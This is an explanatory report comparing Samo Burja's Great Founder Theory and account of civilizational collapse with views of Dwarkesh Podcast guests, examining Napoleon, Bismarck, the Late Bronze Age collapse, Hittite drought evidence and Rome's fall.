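# Samo Burja on civilization, founders and AI, compared with guests of the Dwarkesh Podcast

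## Who Burja and Patel are, and whether they recorded an interview

Samo Burja writes about institutions and founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that studies how governments, companies and other organisations work. He argues that a few exceptional founders create the institutions that civilizations depend on, and that these institutions decay after their founders are gone. He sees artificial intelligence as arriving in a civilization exposed to the same decay. Dwarkesh Patel hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, where he interviews historians, economists, scientists and, increasingly, people who build AI at length. His guests have discussed many of Burja's questions, including why Rome fell and how much a single leader can change. No interview of Burja by Patel has turned up, so this report compares Burja's writings and his talks with other hosts to what Patel's guests have said.

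### Burja's work

The firm is named after Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor of unified Germany. In From the New World's *Samo Burja Transcript*, Burja says he greatly admires Bismarck. He credits him with steering Prussia through social, political, economic and diplomatic challenges, and with settling a contest over central Europe that went back at least to the wars of religion. He also stresses how conservative and traditional Prussian society was when it met those challenges. The name fits Burja's interest in how one person, working through an organisation, gets an old society to do something new.

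According to Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020), Bismarck Analysis applies about a decade of sociological research by Burja and his team to clients' questions about strategy and institutional design. Its newsletter, the *Bismarck Brief*, covers particular industries, organisations and influential people. Burja sets out the general theory behind this work in *Great Founder Theory*, a manuscript he has put online. He did not publish it through a university press or a journal, so no referee reviewed the argument before he released it.

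Manifold's *Samo Burja* lists several posts he has held alongside the firm. He is a senior research fellow in political science at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technology. Between 2020 and 2023 he was a fellow at the Long Now Foundation, where he studied what lets an institution last for centuries or millennia. Since 2024 he has chaired the editorial board of *Palladium*, a magazine about the future of governance and society. He also makes a weekly podcast, *Live Players*, with the media entrepreneur Erik Torenberg. The title is Burja's term for people who can still act off-script.

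### Patel's programme

Patel's podcast began as *The Lunar Society* on 22 May 2020, with the economist Bryan Caplan as its first guest. It was billed as talks with "economists, scientists, and philosophers about their big ideas." Patel released eighteen episodes in the first year and a half. Tyler Cowen discussed growth and the cyclical view of history, Charles Murray discussed institutional sclerosis and Rome under the Antonine emperors, and Robin Hanson discussed reforming institutions. None of the episodes was chiefly about AI. The closest were a conversation with the programmer Robert Martin, partly about whether machines could write code, and part of an episode with the economist David Friedman about automation.

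Over the following year Patel often discussed founders and builders. He talked about the men behind PayPal with Jimmy Soni, who had written about them, and asked the historian Alexander Mikaberidze whether Napoleon would have made a good startup founder. He asked Kenneth Jackson a similar question about Robert Moses, the master builder of New York. In December 2022 a Dwarkesh Podcast episode with the finance writer Byrne Hobart had segments headed "Where are today's Great Founders?" and "What Great Founders Have In Common". "Great Founders" is Burja's phrase, but the headings don't show whether Patel or Hobart got it from him.

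Patel's podcast had clearly turned toward AI by the first half of 2024, when he interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, John Schulman of OpenAI and the AI researcher François Chollet within four months. In March 2025 he announced in *Dwarkesh Podcast* his book *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025. Of the 27 episodes and recorded essays on the podcast's feed between 5 February and 1 October 2026, 20 concern AI or the chips it runs on, judging by their titles and descriptions. Most of the other seven are about history: Ada Palmer on Machiavelli and on Renaissance Florence, David Reich on the Bronze Age, and Si Sheppard on how a few hundred Spanish soldiers toppled two empires.

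So both men cover AI and the history of empires. Burja came to AI through that history, while Patel came to it from an interest in growth, talent and decline, and still interviews people about past empires.

### The record of episodes

No episode with Burja appears in the available listings of Patel's programme. The page of *The Lunar Society* covers episodes up to 5 October 2021, and the Dwarkesh Podcast feed covers those from then to the start of February 2023. Patel's own archive and a Dwarkesh Podcast listing for the spring of 2025 cover the end of January 2024 to 1 October 2026. Episodes from February 2023 to January 2024 and from the weeks since 1 October 2026 remain unchecked. The known guests in those last weeks are the biographer Robert Caro and the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Three early episodes, with Charlie Jungheim, Paul Frazee and the blogger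 Roger's Bacon, are missing from the catalogue of Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* (2022), so a deleted interview with Burja would not appear there either. No joint appearance elsewhere has turned up, although nobody has searched conference programmes for one. The closest connection is that Spencer Greenberg interviewed both men for his podcast Clearer Thinking, Burja on 19 August 2021 and Patel on 5 December 2024, the latter for Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024).

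Burja and Patel may have recorded an interview in one of the unchecked months, but Patel's audience is large enough that someone would probably have noticed. Until a recording or transcript appears, there is nothing to quote.

### Where Burja's views come from

Burja has given many interviews to other people. The earliest used here is the *Palladium* salon of 13 July 2020, in which Wolf Tivy and Ash Milton of the magazine asked him about great founders, political transitions and "intellectual dark matter". He uses that term for unpublished knowledge that must exist because things work. The Greenberg conversation of August 2021 covers long history and the collapse of civilizations. Foresight Institute's *Samo Burja* is about how institutions store the knowledge they need to renew themselves. The episode of *Manifold*, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, covers intellectuals, culture and technology.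 It dates from 2024 or later, because Burja already chaired *Palladium*.

Three more conversations deal with AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players*, Nathan Labenz asks Burja about chips, relations between the United States and China, and AI safety. In *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI*, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted on 12 June 2026, Theo Jaffee asks about industry, falling birth rates and state capacity as well as AI. In *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, the first episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, the host, Nevin, asks Burja about AI, founders and decline. (The singularity is the hoped-for or feared point at which technology, above all AI, advances faster than people can follow or predict.) The dates of the Labenz and Nevin recordings are uncertain, as are those of the Foresight episode and the talk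 about Bismarck. This uncertainty matters a good deal for the remarks on AI but hardly at all for those on ancient history.

Patel's forecasts have changed since early June 2025, when he published "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", so quoting that essay as his present view would misrepresent him. AGI here means AI that can do most of what people can do. In a recorded essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 13 November 2026, he recalled that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, at least "the better part of a decade" away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said he expected superintelligence by 2030.

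An interview is good evidence that a person held a position on a given date, but poor evidence that the position is right. Patel's July 2022 interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is a clear example. Patel asked whether the success of FTX and its sister firm Alameda meant that the world was full of easy opportunities, and Bankman-Fried mostly agreed. FTX went bankrupt four months later, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. By 1 December 2022 Patel was asking Hobart what had happened.

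Nobody has accused Burja of anything like that, but his case has a milder weakness, which is that several of his hosts were also his colleagues. Torenberg, who makes *Live Players* with him, also co-hosts Labenz's programme, and *Palladium* later made Burja the head of its editorial board. Such hosts are good at drawing out a theory but have less reason to look for counterexamples. Patel's guests are useful for this because many of them specialize in the periods Burja writes about.

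### Burja's basic terms

Burja builds his arguments from a small set of terms, which he developed in *Great Founder Theory* and in shorter essays. The terms are easy to misread because they sound like ordinary English. Bismarck's career illustrates several of them, though Burja might choose different episodes.

A **functional institution** is an organisation that achieves its purpose, and Burja holds that most organisations do not. In 2021 the software writer Patrick McKenzie used the chat service Discord to run a small team that helped Americans find Covid vaccines. Volunteers phoned pharmacies to ask whether they had doses, then posted the answers. Patel's July 2024 interview with McKenzie presents the episode as an example of broken incentives, since public bodies with far more money already had the job of getting people vaccinated. By Burja's definition, McKenzie's team was functional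 and some of those public bodies were not, at least for that task.

The definition works well there because everyone agrees on what the purpose was. It is harder to apply to a university or a foreign ministry, which has several purposes, including some its leaders would rather not state. Whether such an institution counts as failing depends on which purpose the observer chooses, so the claim that most institutions fail is only as well supported as those choices.

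A **live player** is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things they have not done before, while a dead player follows a script. Bismarck, for example, was a conservative monarchist, yet in 1867 he let all adult men vote for the new North German parliament, and in the 1880s he created state insurance for workers. Neither was a usual policy for Prussian conservatives. A live player may do great harm, so the label is not praise. A dead player can also be powerful. A large company can follow the same script profitably for decades, and an outsider will struggle to tell it from a live player until conditions change and the script stops working. An obvious mistake is to wait for the outcome and then call the winner live. Burja partly avoids this in his newsletter and podcast by assessing people and organisations whose outcomes are not yet known.

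**Social technology** is a designed and teachable way of coordinating people, such as a legal code or a form of company. The definition excludes customs that nobody designed and knacks that a leader can't teach to others. Bismarck's sickness insurance law of 1883 closely fits this definition. Workers paid two thirds of the contributions and employers one third, and local funds held the money and provided sick pay and treatment to workers who fell ill. Because the scheme consisted of rules, other countries could study and adapt it without Bismarck. David Lloyd George went to Germany in 1908 to study its social insurance, and Britain passed its own National Insurance Act in 1911.

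A **tradition of knowledge** is a body of skill and understanding passed from teacher to student, and it is dead when only its outward forms are passed on. Patel belongs, in a small way, to a living one, because he took a university class on quantum computing from Scott Aaronson, who does research in the field. Aaronson has been a guest on his podcast, as has the physicist David Deutsch, whom Patel introduces as the field's founder. If Aaronson's successors could recite the theorems but no longer prove them or find new ones, the tradition would be dead, but the course could keep its title, textbook and examinations, and no one could tell from enrolment figures. This is why Burja cares about the knowledge that institutions store and thinks that decay can go on for a long time before anyone sees it.

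The **succession problem** is the difficulty of handing both the power and the skill to run an institution to the next leader. An heir may inherit the office without the ability, or have the ability and never get the office. In March 1890 the young emperor Wilhelm II forced Bismarck out and made Leo von Caprivi chancellor. The transfer of power was orderly, but within months the new government let Bismarck's secret treaty with Russia lapse. By 1894 Russia had allied itself with France, which Bismarck had spent two decades trying to prevent. Historians disagree about how much the treaty could have done by then, and about how far anyone, including Bismarck, could have made his diplomacy work. If even he could not, the problem was the system he had built rather than his successors' lack of skill. The same uncertainty applies to any institution that fails soon after its founder leaves.

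## Great founders and how institutions begin

Great Founder Theory is Burja's account of where functional institutions come from. It starts from the claim that few organisations do what they exist to do. Most of the others copy the outward form of the ones that work, which isn't enough. Somebody has to invent a new way of coordinating people, and Burja thinks individuals and small groups do nearly all of this inventing. Because such inventions are scarce and millions of people may then live under one of them, he concludes that a few people shape society far more than everyone else does.

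Talking to Palladium in July 2020, Burja gave legal codes, forms of organised religion and ways of running an army as examples. He accepts that societies produce their founders, and calls himself "kind of a determinist". But he thinks nobody can predict from a society's population or machinery what an unusually creative person in it will come to know and want. So he takes founders as given and studies what they did and how hard it was.

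Burja is more interested in what exceptional people leave behind than in the great events they decide, which are the focus of the older "great man" view of history. On the podcast of the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own systems of government, he contrasted a general who wins a decisive battle with a reformer who builds an army that wins even under bad generals. His example was the American Civil War, in which one side had the industry and the other started with good generals. The host, Mark Lutter, replied that crops and patterns of settlement could explain the North's industry. Burja then asked where the Puritan settlers' culture had come from, and described that culture as a deliberate attempt to re-engineer society. He added that the Franks organised their kingdom very differently from Roman Gaul, on the same land and with similar technology. This is a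 good argument against geography as a complete explanation, but a weaker one for the importance of founders, because a religious movement or an invading people could make the difference without any dominant designer.

### Napoleon's power, his Code and his heir

Burja often returns to Napoleon, whose career is documented well enough to check the theory against. Napoleon's career also illustrates Burja's distinction between owned power, which others cannot easily take away, and borrowed power, which they can withdraw. A job title is usually borrowed, while skill, reputation and personal loyalty are much harder to take away. Burja discussed the distinction with the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy in Invest Like the Best's *The Great Founder Theory of History*.

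In 1796 the Directory, France's government at the time, gave Napoleon command of its army in Italy. It could have recalled him with a letter. He won battles, paid his soldiers partly in coin, and came home with a following of his own, which he used to overthrow the Directory in November 1799.

A founder who relies on borrowed power can build only what the people who granted it will tolerate. Napoleon could reorganise an army as the Directory's general, but he could not rewrite the civil law until he was head of state. Even then, an assembly called the Tribunate attacked the first parts of his civil code in the winter of 1801–02. He withdrew the bills, purged his critics from the assembly and had the whole Code in force by 1804.

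Burja told Palladium that Napoleon's victories mattered less than the Napoleonic Code, his system of conscription and his habit of delegating battlefield decisions, which influenced the Prussian staff system. He also credits Napoleon with reviving the cult of Alexander and Caesar, which gave later politicians a model of the soldier who takes over a state.

Napoleon built partly on other people's work. The revolutionary government had ordered a mass call-up in 1793, and it passed a law on regular conscription in 1798, while he was in Egypt. Four jurists drafted the Code, with several failed drafts from the 1790s to build on, and Napoleon chaired about half of the Council of State's meetings on it. Prussia had issued its own general code in 1794, and Austria followed with a civil code in 1811. Burja's answer is that founders always work with the materials around them, and he told the Charter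 Cities Institute that parts of Napoleon's use of cannon also existed before him. That is a fair defence, but it changes the theory. The founder becomes someone with enough owned power to combine other people's inventions and force them through, and that power may explain more than the inventing does.

Napoleon handled succession badly. In October 1812, while he was in Russia, a detained general named Malet escaped and announced in Paris that the emperor was dead. Several officials believed him and began to cooperate with his new government, and none thought to proclaim Napoleon's infant son emperor. In April 1814 the marshals refused to march on Paris, and Napoleon abdicated. Some of the power that seemed to be his own was borrowed from them. Yet eleven months later, when he returned from exile with no office, the soldiers sent to stop him near Grenoble joined him. Their loyalty was about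 as close to owned power as a person can get, but he couldn't pass it on to his son.

The Code survived anyway, and Prussia's Rhineland kept it until 1900, because trained judges can apply a written code without a Napoleon. The finance writer Byrne Hobart made a related distinction in *Byrne Hobart*, when Patel asked him about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Hobart said that some systems rely on one person's judgement, while others have enough checks that almost anyone can run them adequately. He thought the United States, with nominally the same system, leaned towards personal rule under Franklin Roosevelt and towards rules under Calvin Coolidge. If he is right, good design can reduce an institution's need for gifted successors.

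### Are functional institutions rare?

When Palladium asked why he saw so few live players in charge of institutions, Burja said that very few governments or large companies had adapted quickly to the coronavirus. He blamed the way information travels upward. Careerists prefer to report good news, he said, so eventually every light in the control room is green because the lights are broken. In *Will MacAskill*, an August 2022 interview with Patel, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly recalled that his Facebook acquaintances were already alarmed in January 2020, while established institutions were failing to respond to new evidence.

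A pandemic tests whether an organisation can do something new, but Burja defines a functional institution as one that achieves its purpose. A pensions office that paid everyone on time throughout 2020 was functional, even if it only followed a script. Burja argues from examples, but to show that such offices are rare, someone would have to sample organisations, fix the purpose of each in advance and measure the results.

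Burja's examples of imitation are better. Ambitious Romans climbed a ladder of public offices that tested them as soldiers, judges and administrators. Burja thinks the ladder worked best when it was least standardised. Under the emperors, he says, men became consuls for thirty days just to have held the title. Most of these shortened terms lasted between two and six months, but real power had moved elsewhere. Hobart noticed the same habit in individuals, telling Patel that people who want to be Steve Jobs find his rudeness much easier to copy than his foresight.

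Burja also thinks founders learn by imitation, so imitation can't be the whole problem. Caesar wept before a statue of Alexander, and Napoleon admired them both. Burja says Napoleon was brilliant because he understood which of Alexander's lessons artillery had made obsolete, and this suggests that a good imitator knows why the original worked.

### Designed or grown?

On the Charter Cities Institute's podcast, Lutter put English common law to Burja as a counterexample. Nobody designed it, and it grew over centuries as judges settled the disputes people brought to court. Burja agreed that gradual development is a real force. He said that a living tradition can extend its own principles, whether "through 1,000 small steps, or five large reforms", but that a few people usually set up the framework first. He also argued that people can refound an existing institution, citing the emperor Constantine,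 whose interventions in church politics changed what Christianity became.

Constantine is a good example of refounding, but he doesn't answer the point about common law. Burja could have named Henry II, who sent royal judges around England in the twelfth century and gave them more uniform procedures. But almost any old institution has somebody important near its beginning, and if later reformers also count as founders, hardly any case could contradict the theory. Burja does limit it by saying that founders lay cornerstones and never fully design the final structure. He also calls cities "almost an edge case", since Constantinople and St Petersburg had known founders but Rome has mostly a mythical one.

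Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, offers a rival explanation. In *Joseph Henrich* (March 2025), Patel asked him whether governments degrade without the threat of conquest, and he said yes. He thinks bureaucracies corrode from within, and suggested giving new government departments an expiry date. He and Burja agree up to this point, but Henrich expects renewal to come from competition, as it does among firms, where inefficient ones eventually disappear. Under that kind of selection, working institutions can spread even if nobody understood why they worked.

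Henrich also has evidence that institutions produce exceptional people. He and his colleagues traced the spread of bishoprics across Europe and found that places began to produce more writers, inventors and other creative people after a bishop arrived, an increase that lasted for centuries. Regions that had spent longer under the Church also took out more patents between 1980 and 2014, even when compared within the same country. These are correlations, and the Church may have favoured places that were already promising. If the effect is real, though, institutions produce gifted people as well as being created by them. Burja could reply that Constantine had reshaped that Church, so each side can explain the other's evidence.

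### Would someone else have done it?

A founder shapes history only if things would have gone differently without them. When Patel asked MacAskill which careers make the most difference in this sense, MacAskill distinguished technology from values. He thinks Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat, saved perhaps tens of millions of lives rather than the billion he often gets credit for, because others would soon have made similar advances. The incentives to develop useful technology are so strong that many routes lead to it. Religions and moral ideas have no such incentives behind them, so he gives far more weight to Jesus, Muhammad, Confucius and Marx. He would add dictators, because a dictatorship depends heavily on one person's beliefs and character.

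This partly supports Burja, who also ranks Confucius highly, though for another reason. Burja told the Charter Cities Institute that people overrate Confucius as a source of ethics and underrate him as a political revolutionary who taught bureaucrats how to take power and justify using it.

MacAskill's reasoning gives Burja's theory less support when applied to other forms of social technology. An army that conscripts efficiently beats one that doesn't, so the loser has a strong reason to copy it. France's revolutionary government adopted mass conscription under threat of invasion, years before Napoleon took power. Prussia rebuilt its army after Napoleon crushed it in 1806, much as a firm copies a competitor's machine. No comparable pressure would have produced Mormonism without Joseph Smith. Burja's idea of social technology therefore seems to cover both inventions that rivals would have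 reached anyway and inventions that depended on one person, and his theory is much stronger for religions than for armies.

Henrich is more doubtful about the importance of individuals. He told Patel that Einstein belonged to a small reading group whose books contained the main ideas that went into special relativity, and that he examined devices for synchronising trains at the patent office. Henri Poincaré reached the same equations at about the same time but interpreted them less radically. Henrich thinks others would probably have found general relativity too, while MacAskill allows that Einstein may have brought it forward by decades. Patel objected that Einstein made several unrelated discoveries in 1905, which a good reading group hardly explains. Henrich conceded that "obviously he's a special individual", but added that Einstein was wrong about quantum mechanics for the second half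 of his career.

Einstein's case shows how easily a famous person gets the credit for a network's work, though it can't refute a theory about lawgivers, because physics is quite different from building institutions. Burja guessed, speaking to Palladium, that about 80 per cent of Silicon Valley's companies would exist even if nobody there believed in founders, but that the missing 20 per cent would be the most interesting. When Patel asked about Bell Labs and its Nobel prizes, MacAskill granted that the right environment might make researchers ten times as productive, but said that a society's culture and population size matter much more over the long run. Burja would probably answer, as he did about the Puritans, that somebody created that culture.

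### Spotting founders before they succeed

Burja told Palladium that the appearance of founders is "stochastic", meaning partly random, and that he does not know how to estimate the odds. He expects fewer where there are few resources to command. Training sometimes works, as it did with John Stuart Mill, who was educated to be Jeremy Bentham's successor. But Burja noted that we may never hear of the children for whom it failed.

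Burja was more specific when Lutter asked what to look for in the founder of a city. He wanted a stubborn attachment to one place, familiarity with several cultures, and about ten collaborators who had stayed through some conflict. An investor could check the collaborators before putting in money. The attachment is harder to judge because, as he told the Charter Cities Institute, believing that an empty plot will become the centre of the world is delusional until it comes true.

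Patel asked Hobart how to tell a visionary from a "collapsing star", and Hobart's first answer was that "you wait about 200 years". He is unsure even about Alexander, who paid his troops with loot from the cities they took. Alexander therefore had to keep attacking, and may simply have been escaping one crisis after another. Hobart suggested checking whether a leader has a long-term plan and a point at which to stop. But Stalin had long-term plans, he said, and people with a natural stopping point tend to be less ambitious. He was more confident about looking for places than for people, and recommended institutions that have stagnated for years and have just admitted someone young and disruptive.

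The section of that episode titled "What Great Founders Have In Common" is mostly about fanaticism. Hobart wants brilliant people with extreme ideas to advise and someone steadier to decide, as he thinks happened when George Washington led a country full of pamphleteers. Burja wants almost the opposite. He told Palladium that the best people mix thought and action freely, and he regards Alexander as Aristotle's intellectual successor.

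Burja does mention failures. He warned that anyone who thinks they are Caesar is much more likely to be Pompey or Crassus. He guessed that for each Joan of Arc, ten or fifteen people lose their belief that they can change anything, then said the true number might be in the thousands. But testing whether founders' traits explain their success would require a systematic count that includes the failures. One could start with, say, every new American sect of the 1830s and 1840s, and record what each founder was like before anyone knew the outcome. The list would include Joseph Smith and also John Humphrey Noyes, whose Oneida commune became a joint-stock company in 1881 after he failed to install his son as leader. If Noyes and the others had the same traits as Smith, those traits would not explain Smith's success.

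### What would refute the theory

When a listener asked whether founders need a society with a shared theory of history, Burja told Palladium that Great Founder Theory is "somewhat invariant" to belief. He said it is true if people reject it and even truer if they accept it, because more of them will then try to found things. He was talking about belief, not claiming that no evidence could count against the theory. Evidence against it would include a series of well-documented, working institutions that no small group had set up, or rival states independently arriving at the same social technology, as Prussia, France and Austria may have done with their legal codes. Patel remarked to MacAskill that a dictator's death can change a whole regime, and founders' accidental deaths should allow a similar comparison. If movements that lost their founder early to illness did as well as the rest, the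 founder was probably not essential.

Ancient cases make poor tests, because societies tend to credit founders with customs that nobody designed. Burja names Moses and Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, as people who set up social systems, but historians doubt that either existed as tradition describes him. Burja discussed the risk of mythologising founders on Invest Like the Best. Real founders can also be overlooked. Burja complains that we credit the Library of Alexandria to its philosophers and forget Ptolemy, the king whose family set it up.

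## Why civilizations collapse, and the Bronze Age case

Burja also cites the Library of Alexandria as an example of decline. In Clearer Thinking's *Why do civilizations collapse?* (2021), he said that the Romans who conquered Egypt either stopped supporting the library's scholars or could no longer tell a good philosopher from a populariser. He compared Archimedes, who ran experiments, with Pliny, who in his view wrote popular science for Latin readers who had never seen the Greek originals. Once the originals are lost, a society can have many books about science but nobody able to do science.

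Collapse usually means a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political, economic and technical complexity. Burja uses the word for slow declines too. In *Why Civilizations Collapse*, which he wrote in 2020 and Palladium published in 2024, he describes a process in which most of a society's large institutions vanish. People also become poorer and less safe, travel less far, and lose much of their knowledge. He uses the Bronze Age as his example of a sudden collapse and the Byzantine Empire as his example of a slow one.

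### How one failure leads to others

Burja starts his account with the succession problem. A pharaoh's son, for example, needed both his father's understanding of diplomacy, public order and famine and his father's base of support. Circumstances also change, so even a competent heir may inherit an institution suited to an earlier century.

After a failed succession, an institution can keep its form even though it no longer does its job. Burja imagines an Institute of Pottery that can no longer train good potters. Its staff would be unlikely to admit this, and examinations don't reliably expose the problem either. He told Greenberg that almost every Chinese dynasty introduced a new civil service examination because candidates had learned to pass the old one without understanding the subject. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.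 The history is less regular than he suggests, since the Qing largely kept the Ming examination.

Traditions of knowledge then die. Burja's modern example is FOGBANK, a classified material used in American nuclear weapons. Staff made it in the 1980s, but their successors needed ten years and millions of dollars to make it again. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity that the original workers didn't know about and that modern purification removed. So the original workers could not have taught their successors to keep it. The case supports Burja's view that working institutions depend on unwritten knowledge, but it also shows that a rich society can sometimes recover what it has lost.

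One institution's failure spreads because others depend on it. If engineering schools decline, companies hire worse engineers, and eventually their managers can't tell who the good ones are. Meanwhile, Burja says, elites stop directing society and protect their own incomes instead, and old organisations crowd out new ones that might do better. When a drought or plague arrives, the people with the power to change things have the most to lose by doing so. He compares the shock to breaking a hip, which is far more dangerous at eighty than at twenty.

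By this stage the society can no longer maintain what it built. Burja counts about twelve dark ages in Eurasia and says that only small-scale farming and metalworking routinely survived them, because villages can organise that work themselves. He concludes that social technology always fails before material technology does.

Burja also thinks that people rarely notice a slow collapse, and that Roman writers never described their civilization as declining. The second claim is wrong, because the historian Zosimus wrote a work around 500 AD to explain how the Romans had lost their empire. In the Palladium essay, Burja suggests that Rome's economy shrank by about 1 per cent a year for two centuries. That would have left about 13 per cent of it, but he gives no estimate of Roman output that shows such a fall.

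### What happened around 1200 BC

The Late Bronze Age collapse is a good test of this account because several connected states faced the same crisis and fared differently. The notes to a July 2025 episode of the podcast *Moment of Zen* with Burja list two patterns of collapse: a state overextends its armies and runs out of money, or a complex trade network breaks down, as in the Bronze Age.

The main powers were Egypt, Assyria, Babylon and the Hittite Empire, which ruled most of what is now Turkey. Small palace kingdoms in Mycenaean Greece lay at the edge of this system. All of them needed bronze, which is about nine parts copper to one part tin. According to Big Think's *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected*, the copper came from Cyprus and most of the tin from Afghanistan, so a Greek king could not arm his soldiers from local supplies.

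In his January 2026 essay *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction*, the historian Bret Devereaux dates the main wave of destruction to about 1220–1170 BC. Greece was already unstable by 1250, when its rulers were strengthening their fortifications. Nearly all the Greek palaces fell between about 1200 and 1180. Fire destroyed Ugarit, a trading city on the Syrian coast, around 1190. Its king had been writing to his Hittite overlords for reinforcements, and the fire baked the clay tablets that preserve his letters. The Hittite Empire was gone by about 1170.

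Egypt survived, although it had a civil war around 1188 and had to fight off the Sea Peoples, a mixed group of seaborne invaders, about ten years later. It lost its power abroad, and central rule failed in the 1070s. Assyria shrank to its homeland and later built a much larger empire. Babylon had largely stabilised by the 1160s, before its neighbour Elam overran it. Some cities in the worst-hit regions also escaped, including Athens and the ports of Sidon and Byblos.

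Greece lost the most. Its people stopped building large stone structures, mostly abandoned town life, and lost their script, Linear B. They did not write again until the eighth century BC, when they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

Burja generalises too much from Greece. In the Palladium essay he describes a "total disappearance of writing" after the collapse, but scribes in Egypt and Mesopotamia never stopped working. He also told Greenberg that Mesopotamia's cities crumbled until herders grazed sheep among the ruins, but Devereaux finds little or no destruction of cities there in these decades, and the great cities remained. By Burja's own definition, the Greek palace kingdoms and the Hittite Empire collapsed, while Egypt, Assyria and Babylon declined.

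### The drought in the Hittite lands

Climate researchers had long suspected a dry period around 1200 BC, but they could not identify particular years from most of their evidence. In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (2023), Manning, Kocik and colleagues used juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. Junipers in this region grow less when late spring and summer are dry, so a narrow ring also suggests a poor year for grain. Around 18 of the trees were alive in 1200 BC.

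The team first removed the effect of age, since old trees grow thinner rings, and did this in six ways to check that the result didn't depend on the method. At a modern weather station 17 kilometres from Gordion, rainfall fell below 250 millimetres, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, in 6.25 per cent of years. The team therefore counted a year as disastrous if its ring was among the narrowest 6.25 per cent, and looked for consecutive disastrous years. Between about 1270 and 1135 BC they found only one such run, the three years from 1198 to 1196. At least half of the twelve years from 1198 to 1187 were among the driest fifth.

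Carbon from four of the trees provided a second check. In dry weather a tree closes the pores in its leaves to save water, which changes the ratio of two forms of carbon in its wood. These ratios indicate dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192 BC, with a peak around 1195. The two methods agree well, though the carbon sample is small.

Three bad years matter because traditional farmers stored only enough to survive one. Hattusa was far from the sea, and nobody could haul enough grain there overland. Archaeologists also now think the royal administration left the city before anyone burned it, which fits a failing food supply at least as well as a sudden attack.

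The dates could be off by about three years either way. No junipers grow around Gordion today, so Manning and colleagues could not convert ring widths into rainfall. They also had to assume that a drought at Gordion reached Hattusa, an assumption that modern weather patterns support. Above all, they acknowledge having no direct evidence that the drought caused the collapse, though they conclude that it contributed.

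### Drought, trade or decay?

In *Tree Rings, Drought, and the Collapse of the Hittite Empire* (2023), the archaeologist Eric Cline thinks drought was probably the main force behind the crisis, as part of a "perfect storm" with earthquakes, invasions, rebellions and perhaps disease. Devereaux points out a pattern that gives this view some support. Greece, Anatolia and the Levant, which suffered most, relied on rain, while Egypt and Mesopotamia irrigated from rivers. But Athens and Byblos were also in the rain-fed zone and survived, so rainfall can't explain everything. Conditions also varied within Greece. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience*, a 2026 paper on northern Greece, treats drought as one of several causes of the palaces' fall, alongside migration, unstable trade and earthquakes.

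Trade breakdown explains how the crisis spread better than how it started. The fall of the Greek palaces and the Hittite state removed customers and suppliers, and produced refugees and raiders who attacked the remaining states. Tablets from the Greek palace at Pylos list smiths who received no bronze, which some scholars take as a sign of shortage before the palace fell. But nobody has shown that a tin shortage brought down the first palaces. Supply also recovered in new forms. *First evidence of bronze production in the Iron Age I southern Levant* (2025) links bronze made there after the collapse to copper from the Arabah Valley, on the border of modern Israel and Jordan.

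The evidence for institutional decay is weaker. Burja says that social technology fails first, but scribes at Pylos were still recording rowers, coastal lookouts and supplies of metal shortly before the palace burned. Greece then lost writing because the palaces that employed scribes were gone. Burja also says that skills vanish when nobody will pay for them anymore, and this fits Greece well. But the political collapse came before the loss of knowledge, which is the reverse of the order he proposes.

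The Hittites are a better case for him. They had lived with plague, rebellion and rival claimants to the throne for centuries, and by 1200 BC Assyria and Egypt had put them on the defensive. The tree rings show another three years of extreme drought in 1494–1492 BC, which the Hittite kingdom survived. If the two droughts were equally severe, something about the state must have made the later one more dangerous. Manning and colleagues suggest that the empire had entered a "rigidity trap", in which a long-successful system becomes too uniform to adjust. This is close to Burja's idea of a society that can no longer adapt. But this is only one comparison, and the later drought came in the middle of a longer dry period.

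The Hittite case also weakens his dismissal of climate. Burja told Greenberg that climate mostly pushes back frontiers, such as the Norse settlements in Greenland, and becomes decisive only for societies already in trouble. But drought struck the centre of the Hittite empire. The best explanation combines several causes. War had strained these states, drought cut their food supply, and raids and lost trade spread the damage from one state to the next. Decay may explain why the Hittites couldn't recover, but there is too little evidence to call it the main cause.

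### Plague and cold in the Roman Empire

Kyle Harper, a historian at the University of Oklahoma, gives nature a much larger role in the fall of Rome. In *Why Rome actually fell* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he and Patel discuss a plague that killed 60 per cent or more of the population in many areas. It was caused by the same bacterium as the Black Death 800 years later. Volcanic eruptions in quick succession had also cooled the climate and brought famine. Patel said he invited Harper because few other authors can connect biology, economics, history and climate in this way.

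A disease that kills more than half of a city could wreck even a well-run government. It kills teachers and students together, so it can end a tradition of knowledge that was healthy the year before. Burja accepts that outsiders can destroy a sound society. He told Greenberg that the Persian Empire showed no real sign of decadence and was unlucky to face Alexander. The same reasoning should apply to a deadly enough disease.

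The dates limit how much this plague can explain. It reached the Mediterranean in 541 AD, and the last western emperor had lost his throne in 476. The archaeological record that Burja cites shows many large Roman cities emptying in the fourth and fifth centuries. Plague and cold therefore help explain why the eastern emperor Justinian couldn't hold the lands he reconquered in the west, but they did not cause the first collapse there. Harper's book *The Fate of Rome* also covers epidemics in the second and third centuries, which are more relevant to the western empire. The death toll of the sixth-century plague is also disputed. In 2019 the historian Lee Mordechai and colleagues examined papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen, and found no sign of losses on the scale that Harper describes.

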